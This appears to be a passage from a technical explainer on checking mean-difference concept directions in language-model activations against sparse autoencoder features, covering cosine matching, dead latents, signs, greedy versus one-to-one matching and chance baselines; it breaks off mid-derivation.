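# Checking concept directions against sparse autoencoder features: cosine matching, dead latents and weak matches

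## Mean-difference directions, sparse autoencoders and why they are compared

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and much of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside such models) involves working out what those lists represent. Many concepts seem to behave like directions, so that when a text is about medicine, for example, the numbers shift in a particular way. Researchers commonly find such directions in two ways. They can average the numbers over examples with the concept and over examples without it, then subtract one average from the other. Or they can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks the numbers down into a large set of recurring directions without using any labels. Checking a concept direction from the first method against an SAE means looking for a similar direction among those the SAE has learned. The result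 is usually a single number, a cosine similarity, which takes seconds to compute and is rather easy to misread.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each place in the stack, the network holds a vector for each token, a list of numbers called an activation. In Pythia-160M, a small model that researchers often study, each activation has 768 numbers. It can therefore be treated as a point in 768-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point, which is why people talk about directions.

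*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture of how activations change from layer to layer. Each token has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, the model's initial vector for that piece of text. In each layer, an attention part brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, processes each token separately. Both parts read from the stream and add their results back to it, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

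For layer *i*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, write this as

$$r_i \approx r_{i-1} + a_i + m_i$$

where $r_{i-1}$ is the stream before the layer, $a_i$ the attention output, $m_i$ the MLP output and $r_i$ the stream afterwards. These are the usual places to read activations. The labels in Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, a public collection of SAEs for one model, are typical: resid_post for the stream after the layer, attn_out and mlp_out for the two outputs. The stream is a running total and the outputs are single contributions to it. Any one contribution is typically a small fraction of the total, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, point out.

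A site is the exact place where someone reads the activations, specified by the model version, the layer, the kind of output, the token position and whether this is before or after normalisation (a rescaling step). Short labels hide differences between sites. For example, the attention SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) take the heads' results before the final linear map, so their inputs are not the vectors that the layer adds to the stream. Another researcher could use the same label for the attention output after that map and get vectors in a different space.

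### The mean-difference direction

Take a set of activations from texts with a concept, $h^+$, and a set from texts without it, $h^-$, all from the same site. The mean-difference direction is

$$v = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+} h_i^+ \;-\; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-} h_j^-$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ count the activations in each set.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) compute a medical direction in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. Their positive texts are questions and answers from PubMedQA, a biomedical dataset, and their negative texts come from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. They run both sets through a model, average the activations over every token of every response in each set, and subtract the general average from the medical one. This cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being an assistant's answer to a question. In an invented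 three-dimensional example, if the medical average is (4, 1, 7) and the general average is (1, 1, 7), the direction is (3, 0, 0). The third entry is the largest in the medical average, but the subtraction removes it because it is the same in the general average.

Mean-difference directions can also be computed from paired prompts. For a direction meant to capture corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, used 340 pairs. The two prompts in a pair share a multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. Mayne and colleagues subtracted one prompt's activation at that letter from the other's, then averaged the 340 differences. This gives the same result as subtracting one group's average from the other's, but pairing gives tighter control over what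 else varies. Sample sizes also differ a lot. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 144 examples per concept, half of them positive, while Hiramatsu and colleagues drew 8,192 prompt-response pairs from each dataset.

The names for this calculation also vary. "DiffMean", "difference-in-means" and "mean activation difference" all refer to it, and "steering vector" often does. A linear probe is normally a classifier trained to separate the two sets, whose weights then serve as the direction. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sets out the two methods side by side, and they need not give the same vector. But "probe" can also refer to a mean difference. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) report layer-by-layer results for a "probe direction", which they describe as a normalised difference in means. Anyone judging a reported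 match should therefore check the formula as well as the name.

People use these directions for detection and steering. For detection, they take the dot product $h \cdot v$ of a new activation $h$ with the direction $v$. It is large when the activation points that way, so it works as a score for how strongly the concept is present. Wu and colleagues take the highest score over the tokens of a text, and Nayan and colleagues take the average. For steering, people add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and see how the output changes.

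Nayan and colleagues studied both detection and steering of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Their best detection score was an AUROC of 0.86, at layer 6 of a small Llama model. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.) In a larger Llama model, steering with a contrastive direction at three layers at once changed results on three tasks, while random vectors of the same size had none of these effects.

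That is a decent record for such a simple method. Its weakness is that $v$, by definition, contains every average difference between the two piles, including unintended ones. Medical abstracts, for example, differ from general chat in sentence length, formality and density of numbers as well as in subject. Hiramatsu and colleagues argue that such directions tend to mix several concepts, and they cite earlier work in which steering towards "happiness" also made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. A good detection score on similar data does not reveal the problem, because the unintended differences also help with detection. It is therefore appealing to check the direction against a method that does not use the two piles.

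### What a sparse autoencoder learns

SAEs address the problem of representing more concepts than there are dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Neural networks seem to take advantage of this by giving concepts slightly overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlaps cause some interference, but it stays tolerable as long as only a few concepts are present at any one token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) treats superposition as a hypothesis, along with the more basic one that concepts are directions. SAEs rely on both hypotheses.

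If superposition is right, a dictionary with one entry per dimension would be much too small, so SAEs have far more entries than the activation has dimensions. Droste and colleagues trained theirs with 33,024 entries for the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, or 43 per dimension. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million entries.

The network itself is small in design, with one step in and one step out:

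$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The first line is the encoder, which computes a number $f_i(x)$ for each unit of the dictionary from an activation $x$. It takes the dot product of $x$ with the unit's encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), adds a bias, and applies $\sigma$, which sets low values to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each unit has a decoder vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The SAE adds up the decoder vectors of the active units, each multiplied by its unit's $f_i(x)$, and the total $\hat{x}$ should be close to $x$. The difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

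Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises or limits the number of active units, which makes the autoencoder sparse. Some SAEs penalise the size of the units' values. Others keep only the *k* largest values and set the rest to zero (TopK), or learn a separate threshold for each unit (JumpReLU). Droste and colleagues kept 100 of 33,024 units. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so an SAE can miss a sizeable share of the variance.

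A latent is a single unit of an SAE. Many papers call it a feature, but Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" because it distinguishes what the SAE learned from the concept the model is supposed to contain. Whether the two coincide is often disputed. A latent's feature direction is its decoder vector, scaled to length one.

Each latent has an encoder vector, which governs when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is what it contributes when it fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a latent's decoder vector can be geometrically correct even though the latent almost never fires for the concept. Some latents never fire on any input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that these dead latents can make up most of a dictionary.

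An SAE is trained without concept labels. Afterwards, a person or another model interprets a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. For one latent in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, almost all of the strongest activations were on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker activations on similar bridges and other monuments.

### Putting the two side by side

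A mean-difference direction is a difference between averages of activations, and a decoder vector is an ingredient of activations. If both come from the same site they are lists of the same length in the same space, and cosine similarity can compare them:

$$\cos(v, d_i) = \frac{v \cdot d_i}{\|v\|\,\|d_i\|}$$

Dividing by the two lengths makes the cosine depend only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine does not change in proportion to the angle. A value of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees, which is two thirds of the way from the same direction to perpendicular.

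Swapping the positive and negative texts reverses $v$ and flips the sign of every cosine. A strongly negative cosine can therefore be informative too, because it may point to a latent for something that the negative texts had and the positive ones lacked. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) keeps the sign for SAE decoder vectors and drops it only for principal components, the axes of greatest variation in a dataset, because their sign is arbitrary.

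Feeding $v$ into the SAE to see which latents activate can be misleading. When Mayne and colleagues did this with their corrigibility direction, the most active latent had an activation of 95.04. With a vector of zeros as input, the same latent had an activation of 89.06, and most of the other top latents also matched. The encoder is trained on whole activations, which are long vectors with a large constant component. Subtracting one mean from the other removes that component, and the encoder's bias then outweighs what is left. The difference also often has negative amounts of some features, which the encoder cannot represent because its outputs are never negative. Comparing $v$ directly with the decoder vectors avoids both problems.

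Comparing a mean-difference direction with SAE features is useful because the two are found in different ways. The mean difference depends on someone's labels and choice of texts, while the SAE is trained without those labels or datasets to reconstruct activations from a broad body of text. If the medical-minus-general direction lies close to the decoder vector of a latent that fires on medical writing, quirks in one method cannot have caused the other's result. The match therefore seems to provide partly independent support, though not fully independent, since both methods draw on the same model. The researcher can also read the texts that activate the latent. If these are full of numbered references on every subject from law to gardening, the direction may be tracking citations rather than medicine.

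*Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) compared concept directions with SAE features in an image model. The features found reflected the target concepts, but the cosines were all fairly small. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) used probe directions in a sentiment test on Gemma 2 2B. The result was more encouraging, as the latents with the highest cosines were also among the top choices of other methods for picking latents to steer with. In a small exploratory check on Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, Nayan and colleagues found no single clean latent for evaluation awareness. Their direction was "predictive but diffuse" and aligned partly with latents for formatting.

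Results like the first and the last are hard to interpret because the direction carried real information about its concept, but the cosines alone would have made it look doubtful. Agreement and disagreement between the two methods need not carry equal weight. A close match identifies a latent in one dictionary that points in nearly the same direction, while a poor match means only that no such latent was found, possibly for reasons unrelated to the concept.

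## Computing the match, step by step

The calculation takes a few lines of code, and most mistakes happen before the cosine is computed. Any two vectors with the same number of dimensions have a cosine, even if they come from different parts of the network, so the software raises no error when someone uses the wrong layer or confuses the SAE's encoder and decoder.

### Recording the site and collecting activations

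The first step is to identify the SAE's site, which is fixed by training, and compute the concept direction at that same site. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* examines an SAE labeled `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, meaning the residual stream as it enters block 8 of GPT-2 small, and takes its concept directions from the same point. Reusing a direction from another layer saves work, but the same concept can have different directions at different sites, and a low cosine would then be very hard to interpret.

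The record should also include any preprocessing applied to activations before they reach the encoder. Some pipelines subtract a constant vector, such as the average activation, which cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. Dividing all activations by the same number changes the length of the mean difference but not its direction, so it doesn't affect the cosine. Rescaling each entry by a different amount does change the direction. Dividing each activation by its own length can change it too, because some tokens then count for more in the mean. In these last two cases, the means should come from the rescaled activations, since the SAE was trained on those.

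*From Concepts to Components* (2025) defines a mean difference for a specified layer and token position, and the record should include both. The final token is a reasonable choice for short prompts that lead up to the concept. Averaging over all tokens makes more sense for a concept that runs through a whole text, like medical style.

The examples should also vary in wording. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* used eight positive and eight negative handwritten prompts for each of 83 concepts. An earlier batch included template prompts that repeated the same eight sentences for every country, changing only the name. In that batch, fewer concepts had a good match and more of them shared a nearest latent, apparently because directions from one template resemble each other. It is still useful to match the wording of a positive example and its negative partner, because the shared wording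 cancels out, but a sentence frame that appears only in the positive or only in the negative examples does harm.

The next step is to average each set and subtract one mean from the other. A later step runs the individual activations through the SAE, so they should be saved along with the two means.

### Why a mean difference belongs with decoder vectors

A latent's encoder and decoder vectors both have the same number of entries as the concept direction, so either could be compared with it. The reason to use the decoder comes from brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a pattern, which describes how a signal appears in the measurements, from a filter, which one multiplies the measurements by to extract the signal.

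Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. The signal's pattern is (1, 0) because only the first sensor records it. The best filter is (1, −1) because subtracting the second sensor's reading removes the heartbeat. Half of the filter's weight is on a sensor that doesn't record the signal.

A mean difference is a pattern, and the weights of a trained classifier are a filter. For a linear discriminant, a standard classifier, the relation between them is

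$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within each class, which describes how the entries vary together. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves the same relation for logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, when both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance.

In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the mean difference is (3, 0). The covariance matrix has 1.02 and 0.15 on its diagonal and −0.30 off it, and the weights are proportional to (1, 2). The larger weight is on the second channel, where the classes have the same mean. That weight is useful because using both channels raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92. The cosine between the weights and the mean difference is only 0.45, although each vector is correct for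 its own purpose.

The gap can be even wider in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on activations from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether inserting a given activation into a run without reasoning would produce the right answer. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while the pattern and the mean difference were nearly identical in direction, with a cosine of 0.99.

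The probe weights were also less stable than the mean difference. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the mean difference. Any two versions shared about three quarters of their training data, so versions trained on separate data would probably have lower cosines for both.

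An SAE latent's decoder vector is the pattern the latent adds to the reconstruction, and its encoder vector acts as a filter. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, explain why the two need not point in the same direction. Transformer activations cluster around a large average direction. If an encoder vector lay within, say, 40 degrees of that average, its latent would fire on nearly every token, which the sparsity limit rules out. Encoder vectors therefore end up almost perpendicular to the average, whatever the concept.

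So a mean difference should be compared with decoder vectors, and a trained probe's weights with encoder vectors. The probe comparison is looser, because a latent's encoder vector also depends on which other latents the dictionary contains. Alternatively, multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance of the activations turns them into a pattern that can be compared with decoder vectors. In the example above, multiplying (1, 2) by the covariance matrix gives (0.42, 0), which points along the mean difference. If the probe was trained on standardised activations, each weight must first be divided by the standard deviation of its entry. Anyone who still has the labelled activations can compute the mean difference directly instead.

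*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025), a paper on image models, uses "encoding direction" for the direction that carries a concept into an activation. In an SAE, the decoder vector does this, so the terms are easy to confuse.

### From decoder vectors to a list of matches

The next step is to divide every decoder vector by its length. Many SAEs already have decoder vectors of length one, and Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain why in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In a ReLU SAE, one could double a latent's activation, halve its decoder vector and get the same reconstruction, so the length means nothing by itself. Dividing a decoder vector by its length preserves the reconstruction only if the latent's activations are multiplied by that length. Vectors of length zero need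 separate handling because they have no direction, and dividing by zero produces an undefined value that some software returns as the maximum.

The next step is to drop the dead latents. A dead latent's decoder vector may lie close to the concept direction by chance, and no texts activate the latent to show what it represents. Dropping dead latents also leaves fewer candidates, which affects how high the best match would be by chance alone.

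Calling a latent dead requires stating how many tokens were checked. Paulo and Belrose counted how often latents fired over 10 million tokens. A latent that fires once per million tokens would show up in such a count, but would probably look dead over 100,000. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) instead treats a latent as alive if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors exceeds 0.1. This shortcut is quick, needs no text and catches latents whose weights have collapsed, but it does not measure firing. A count is better when there is computing time for it. Saving the dropped latents' cosines in a separate list is useful because a close match among them may help explain a poor match among the rest.

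With the concept direction also scaled to length one, a single matrix multiplication gives every cosine, using only the SAE's weights and the direction. Droste and colleagues point out that when two SAE features match, their similar decoder vectors do not show that they are active on the same tokens. Running the saved activations through the encoder provides some of this missing information by showing how often each latent fires on the positive and on the negative examples.

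It is better to report the best five or ten matches than only the first, because an SAE can divide one concept among several narrower latents (feature splitting). *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* suggests feature splitting as the reason some latents that ranked low on activation statistics were still close to the probe direction.

Zhang and Wang describe two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessive words such as "whose". Their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder vectors have a cosine of only 0.21. In a sample where the latents fired 316 and 57 times, they fired together 7 times. A concept direction close to one of these decoder vectors would probably be fairly close to the other too, and listing only the best match would make the concept look narrower than it is.

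Each entry in the list needs the latent's number, the cosine with its sign, and the latent's firing rates on general text and on both sets of examples. It also needs the name of the SAE, because the same number refers to unrelated latents in different SAEs.

### Keeping the sign

Ranking the matches by absolute value keeps strong negative ones from being lost, but the table should still show each match's sign. In a small artificial model, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found pairs of features that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. The SAE had learned one latent for each pair. One of these latents fired on every sample of the feature it was aligned with and on no samples of the opposite feature, even though its absolute cosine with the opposite feature was 0.9997. Without the signs, the table would show both features as almost perfectly recovered.

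The sign also matters when steering with the matched latent. An early version of the same code always steered in the positive direction. On a test case with a negative match, the measured effect was exactly zero because this was the wrong direction and a later step cut off negative values. The revised code stores the cosine and the sign in separate fields, and the steering function will not run without a sign.

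For the corrigibility direction from Mayne and colleagues, latent 14004 fires strongly on the negative prompts and not on the positive ones, so the direction has a large negative component along it. Latent 3517 rarely fires on either set, but its cosine with 14004 is −0.82, so the direction also has a large positive component along 3517. A researcher who kept only positive cosines could easily choose 3517, which has almost nothing to do with the prompts. Comparing the signs and the firing rates on both prompt sets makes 14004 the obvious candidate.

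### Greedy and one-to-one matching

Greedy matching, the simplest method for many concepts, pairs each concept with its nearest latent, even if another concept already has that latent. One-to-one matching pairs each latent with at most one concept and looks for the assignment with the highest average similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm.

Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching for comparing two SAEs. It is a sensible choice for this purpose because, if one SAE is a reshuffled copy of the other, every latent should be matched to its own counterpart. They found that the matching methods agreed for the vast majority of latents.

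A list of concept directions is different, because some concepts may not have a latent of their own. In the GPT-2 small dictionary, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found that only 7 of the 83 concepts reached a cosine of 0.5. Latent 14149 was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Their absolute cosines with it ranged from 0.30 to 0.70, and some of the cosines were positive and others negative. Two other latents were each nearest to five concepts. One-to-one matching would have assigned latent 14149 to one concept and matched the other seven to their second-nearest latent or one further away. This would have hidden the fact that eight concepts shared a nearest latent, which was the best sign that something was wrong.

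The cause is less clear. The latent could respond to many unrelated things, or the dictionary could have too few directions for these concepts. The concept directions might also share a component unrelated to astronomy or law, which is plausible with only 16 prompts per concept. Greedy matching shows that there is a problem, but not which of these explanations is correct.

### Splitting the mean difference into latents and error

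The cosines compare the direction with one latent at a time. It is also possible to account for the whole direction at once, and it takes only the activations already saved. For any activation $h$,

$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i + \varepsilon(h)$$

This is the decoder equation with the reconstruction error $\varepsilon(h)$ added back, so it is true by definition. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) starts from the same equation and ranks latents by how much their activations differ between two inputs.

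Now average over the positive examples, and separately over the negative ones:

$$\bar h^+ = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i \bar f_i^{\,+} d_i + \bar\varepsilon^{\,+} \qquad\qquad \bar h^- = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i \bar f_i^{\,-} d_i + \bar\varepsilon^{\,-}$$

The decoder bias is the same in both lines, so it cancels on subtraction:

$$v = \sum_i \Delta f_i\, d_i + \Delta\varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta f_i$ is the change in latent $i$'s mean activation and $\Delta\varepsilon$ is the change in the mean reconstruction error. The encoder receives only complete activations, which avoids the problems with feeding it $v$ itself. A latent that fires more on the negative examples has a negative $\Delta f_i$.

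Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding both sets before subtracting, for the same reasons, but left testing it to later work. They worried that using the SAE twice would introduce its error twice. The equation does not remove that error, but it isolates it in a separate term, so readers can see how large it is. This error matters for *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), which learns concept directions from latent activations and maps them back through the decoder. The paper warns that the result may be unreliable if the SAE reconstructs the relevant part of the activations poorly.

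It is worth recording the mean difference $v$, the list of $\Delta f_i$, and the full vector $\Delta\varepsilon$, since its direction matters as well as its length. If the two sides of the equation differ by more than rounding error, the likely causes are averaging over different tokens or rescaling the decoder vectors without rescaling their activations to match. Agreement does not prove that the site is right, because the equation also balances at the wrong site, where the SAE reconstructs badly and the error term absorbs the difference.

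The same equation shows where a cosine comes from. Take the dot product of both sides with one decoder vector $d_j$ of length one:

$$v \cdot d_j = \Delta f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \Delta f_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j) + \Delta\varepsilon \cdot d_j$$

Dividing by the length of $v$ gives the cosine. Only the first term on the right is the latent's own change. The second comes from other latents whose decoder vectors overlap with this latent's, and the third comes from activity that the SAE did not reconstruct.

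### An example by hand

For example, a dictionary might have three unit-length feature directions, $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $d_3 = (0, 0, 1)$, and the mean difference might be $v = (3, 1, 0.5)$. The length of $v$ is $\sqrt{9 + 1 + 0.25} \approx 3.20$, and its dot products with the features are 3, 2.6 and 0.5. Dividing these by 3.20 gives cosines of about 0.94, 0.81 and 0.16.

The first two features have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, so both can match the concept even if it involves only one of them. If only the first feature had changed, so that $v$ was (3, 0, 0), the second would still have scored 0.6.

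The cosines alone cannot settle how much the second feature really changed. These are two of the possible accounts of the same $v$:

| | Cosine with $v$ | Change in mean activation, case A | Change in mean activation, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ | 0.94 | 2.25 | 3 |
| $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ | 0.81 | 1.25 | 0 |
| $d_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in mean error | | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

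In case A, the SAE accounts for the whole direction, and the second feature's activation changes. That change contributes 1.25 to the feature's dot product of 2.6, and overlap with the first feature contributes the other 1.35. In case B, the second feature's activation doesn't change. Its cosine of 0.81 comes partly from overlap with the first feature and partly from an error that happens to point in a similar direction. The cosines are identical in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires the recorded activations and error.

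## How high a cosine must be to count

Before judging a best-match cosine such as 0.4, it helps to estimate the chance level and the estimation ceiling, which are more realistic ends of the scale than 0 and 1. The chance level is the best match that an unrelated direction would get in the same dictionary. It is well above 0 because the search keeps the largest of many thousands of cosines. The estimation ceiling is the highest cosine that a direction averaged from a given number of examples can be expected to reach with the true direction. It is below 1 because a limited number of examples leaves some error in the average, so even a latent that captures the concept perfectly won't match it exactly.

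### The best match of a random direction

If a direction is equally likely to point anywhere in $d$ dimensions, its cosine with a fixed feature direction is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The squared entries of a vector of length one add up to 1, so each of the $d$ entries has an average square of $1/d$, and the cosine behaves like one of these entries. In GPT-2 small, where $d$ is 768, the standard deviation is 0.036.

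The search then looks through $M$ latents and keeps the largest cosine. The chance that a single cosine exceeds $t$ standard deviations falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$, so about one latent in $M$ should get past $t = \sqrt{2 \ln M}$. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives

$$\text{chance level} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{d}}$$

For a GPT-2 small SAE with $M = 24{,}576$ latents and $d = 768$ dimensions, the formula $\sqrt{2 \ln M / d}$ puts a random direction's best cosine match at about 0.16, which is slightly high. An early blog post, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, gives the exact version, in which the probability that all $M$ cosines stay below some value is the probability that a single cosine does, raised to the power $M$. By this calculation, the average best match is about 0.15, and 99% of random directions have a best match below about 0.18.

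The same post compared the features of two SAEs trained on the 128-dimensional activations of a tiny language model. The best-match cosines clustered around 0.3 and around 1. The cluster at 0.3 looked almost the same as the results for random vectors, so in that model a best match of 0.3 meant that the other dictionary had no similar feature. In a larger example, Paulo and Belrose trained an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions.

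| Model | Dimensions | Latents | Formula | More exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny language model | 128 | 8,192 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 24,576 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A cosine of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable in the first model and about four times the chance level in the last. The number of latents matters much less than the number of dimensions, because the formula uses only its logarithm. Dropping half of the GPT-2 latents as dead would lower the formula's value only from 0.162 to 0.157.

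### Why the real chance level is higher

The formula assumes that an unrelated direction could point anywhere, and mean differences are not like that. Activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and anything computed by averaging and subtracting activations inherits this. If a direction consists purely of noise with covariance $\Sigma$, its cosine with a unit vector $w$ has a standard deviation of roughly

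$$\sqrt{\frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, the trace, is the total variance over all dimensions. The fraction is the share of the variance that lies along $w$. With evenly spread activations it is $1/d$, which gives the earlier result. If a single direction holds 10% of the variance, the standard deviation is 0.32, almost nine times the value for evenly spread activations in GPT-2 small. An SAE is also likely to have latents near such a direction, since it could hardly reconstruct the activations well without them.

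Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, computed a mean-difference direction against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B from 128 pairs of prompts, and compared it with random directions. Its cosines with directions drawn evenly from the whole 5,120-dimensional space had a standard deviation of 0.014. The standard deviation rose to 0.338 when the random directions were drawn from the space spanned by the eight axes of greatest variation in the activations, which implies that about nine tenths of the sycophancy direction's squared length lay in that space. An unrelated direction from the same space could easily have a cosine of 0.3 or 0.5 with it.

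The chance level should therefore come from directions that resemble the real one in everything except the concept. The procedure is to generate a few hundred of them, find each one's best match among the live latents, and count how many of those matches have a cosine at least as high as the real direction's best match.

The most obvious way to make such directions is to shuffle the labels. This means pooling the positive and negative examples, splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and subtracting one group's mean from the other's. With paired prompts, it means randomly flipping the signs of the pair differences before averaging them. The concept should then cancel out on average, leaving noise with the same uneven spread as the real data.

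In any single shuffle, though, a lot of the concept can survive. Luo and colleagues found that their sign-flipped directions had cosines with the real one that varied with a standard deviation of 0.577, and a quarter of them exceeded 0.5. The amount that survives depends approximately on

$$A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\operatorname{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)}$$

where $d_i$ is here the difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the real direction scaled to length one, and rms is the root mean square. $A$ is large when the individual pairs mostly differ along the same line as their average. Adding more pairs does not help, because the shuffled direction's component along $u$ and its total length shrink at the same rate. In all 21 combinations of prompts, model and layer that Luo and colleagues tried, the standard deviation was at least 0.44.

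Shuffled labels are a strict test of an SAE match, because a shuffled direction that still points towards the concept will also find the concept's latent, and a good match may then fail to stand out. Passing the test is therefore good evidence for a match, but failing it is not much evidence against one. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting $A$ and the cosines between the shuffled directions and the real one, which needs only the saved activations. A less strict alternative is to split only the negative examples into two random groups and subtract their means, so that no positive example affects the resulting direction.

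A baseline made from random vectors with the same covariance as real activations needs no labels. In a blog post on GPT-2 small, Daniel (2024) drew pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and subtracted one from the other. The subtraction cancels the large average activation, which is also absent from a mean difference. Daniel also tried differences between two randomly chosen real activations. Adding either kind of difference to the model's activations changed its output by a similar amount, and far more than adding a direction of the same length chosen uniformly at random. A covariance baseline is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for any habits in how someone writes prompts.

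Directions for unrelated concepts do capture those habits, as long as the same people write the prompts in the same way and in the same numbers. But a direction for cookery may have an excellent latent of its own, so its best match is not really a chance result. It is more useful to compare how well different concepts match the same latent. If the medical direction's best match is a latent at 0.45, one can compute the cosines of fifty other concept directions with that latent. If many of them reach 0.4, the match is weak evidence that the latent represents medicine.

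Anyone checking many concepts also needs a stricter cutoff. If 5% of unrelated directions would exceed the cutoff, about four of 83 concepts would pass by chance.

### How close a correct direction could come

The ceiling depends on how noisy the mean difference is. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the two class means, the one that unlimited examples would give. The computed direction is $v = \delta + e$, where $e$ is the sampling error. Averaging $n$ examples divides their variance by $n$, and the errors of two independent averages add up. With $n_1$ positive and $n_2$ negative examples, and a within-class covariance $S$, the average squared length of the error is therefore

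$$\operatorname{tr}(S)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the one-sided version, in which the concept examples are fixed and the comparison examples vary. If the two classes have different covariances, each term uses the trace of its own class's covariance.

In a space with many dimensions, $e$ will usually be nearly perpendicular to $\delta$. The two then form the short sides of a right-angled triangle with $v$ as the long side, and the cosine between $v$ and $\delta$ is the length of $\delta$ divided by the length of $v$:

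$$\cos(v, \delta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\operatorname{tr}(S)\,(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)}{\|\delta\|^2}}}$$

The approximation is less accurate when a few directions account for most of the variance, because the error may then point partly towards $\delta$ or away from it.

Estimating $S$ and $\delta$ is a nuisance with few examples, partly because the length of $v$ overstates the length of $\delta$. A split-half check avoids this. One divides the examples at random into two halves, each with half of the positives and half of the negatives, computes a direction from each half, and takes the cosine $s$ between them. It is best to average $s$ over many random splits. Each half has half the examples and so twice the squared error. If $q$ stands for the fraction in the formula above, then

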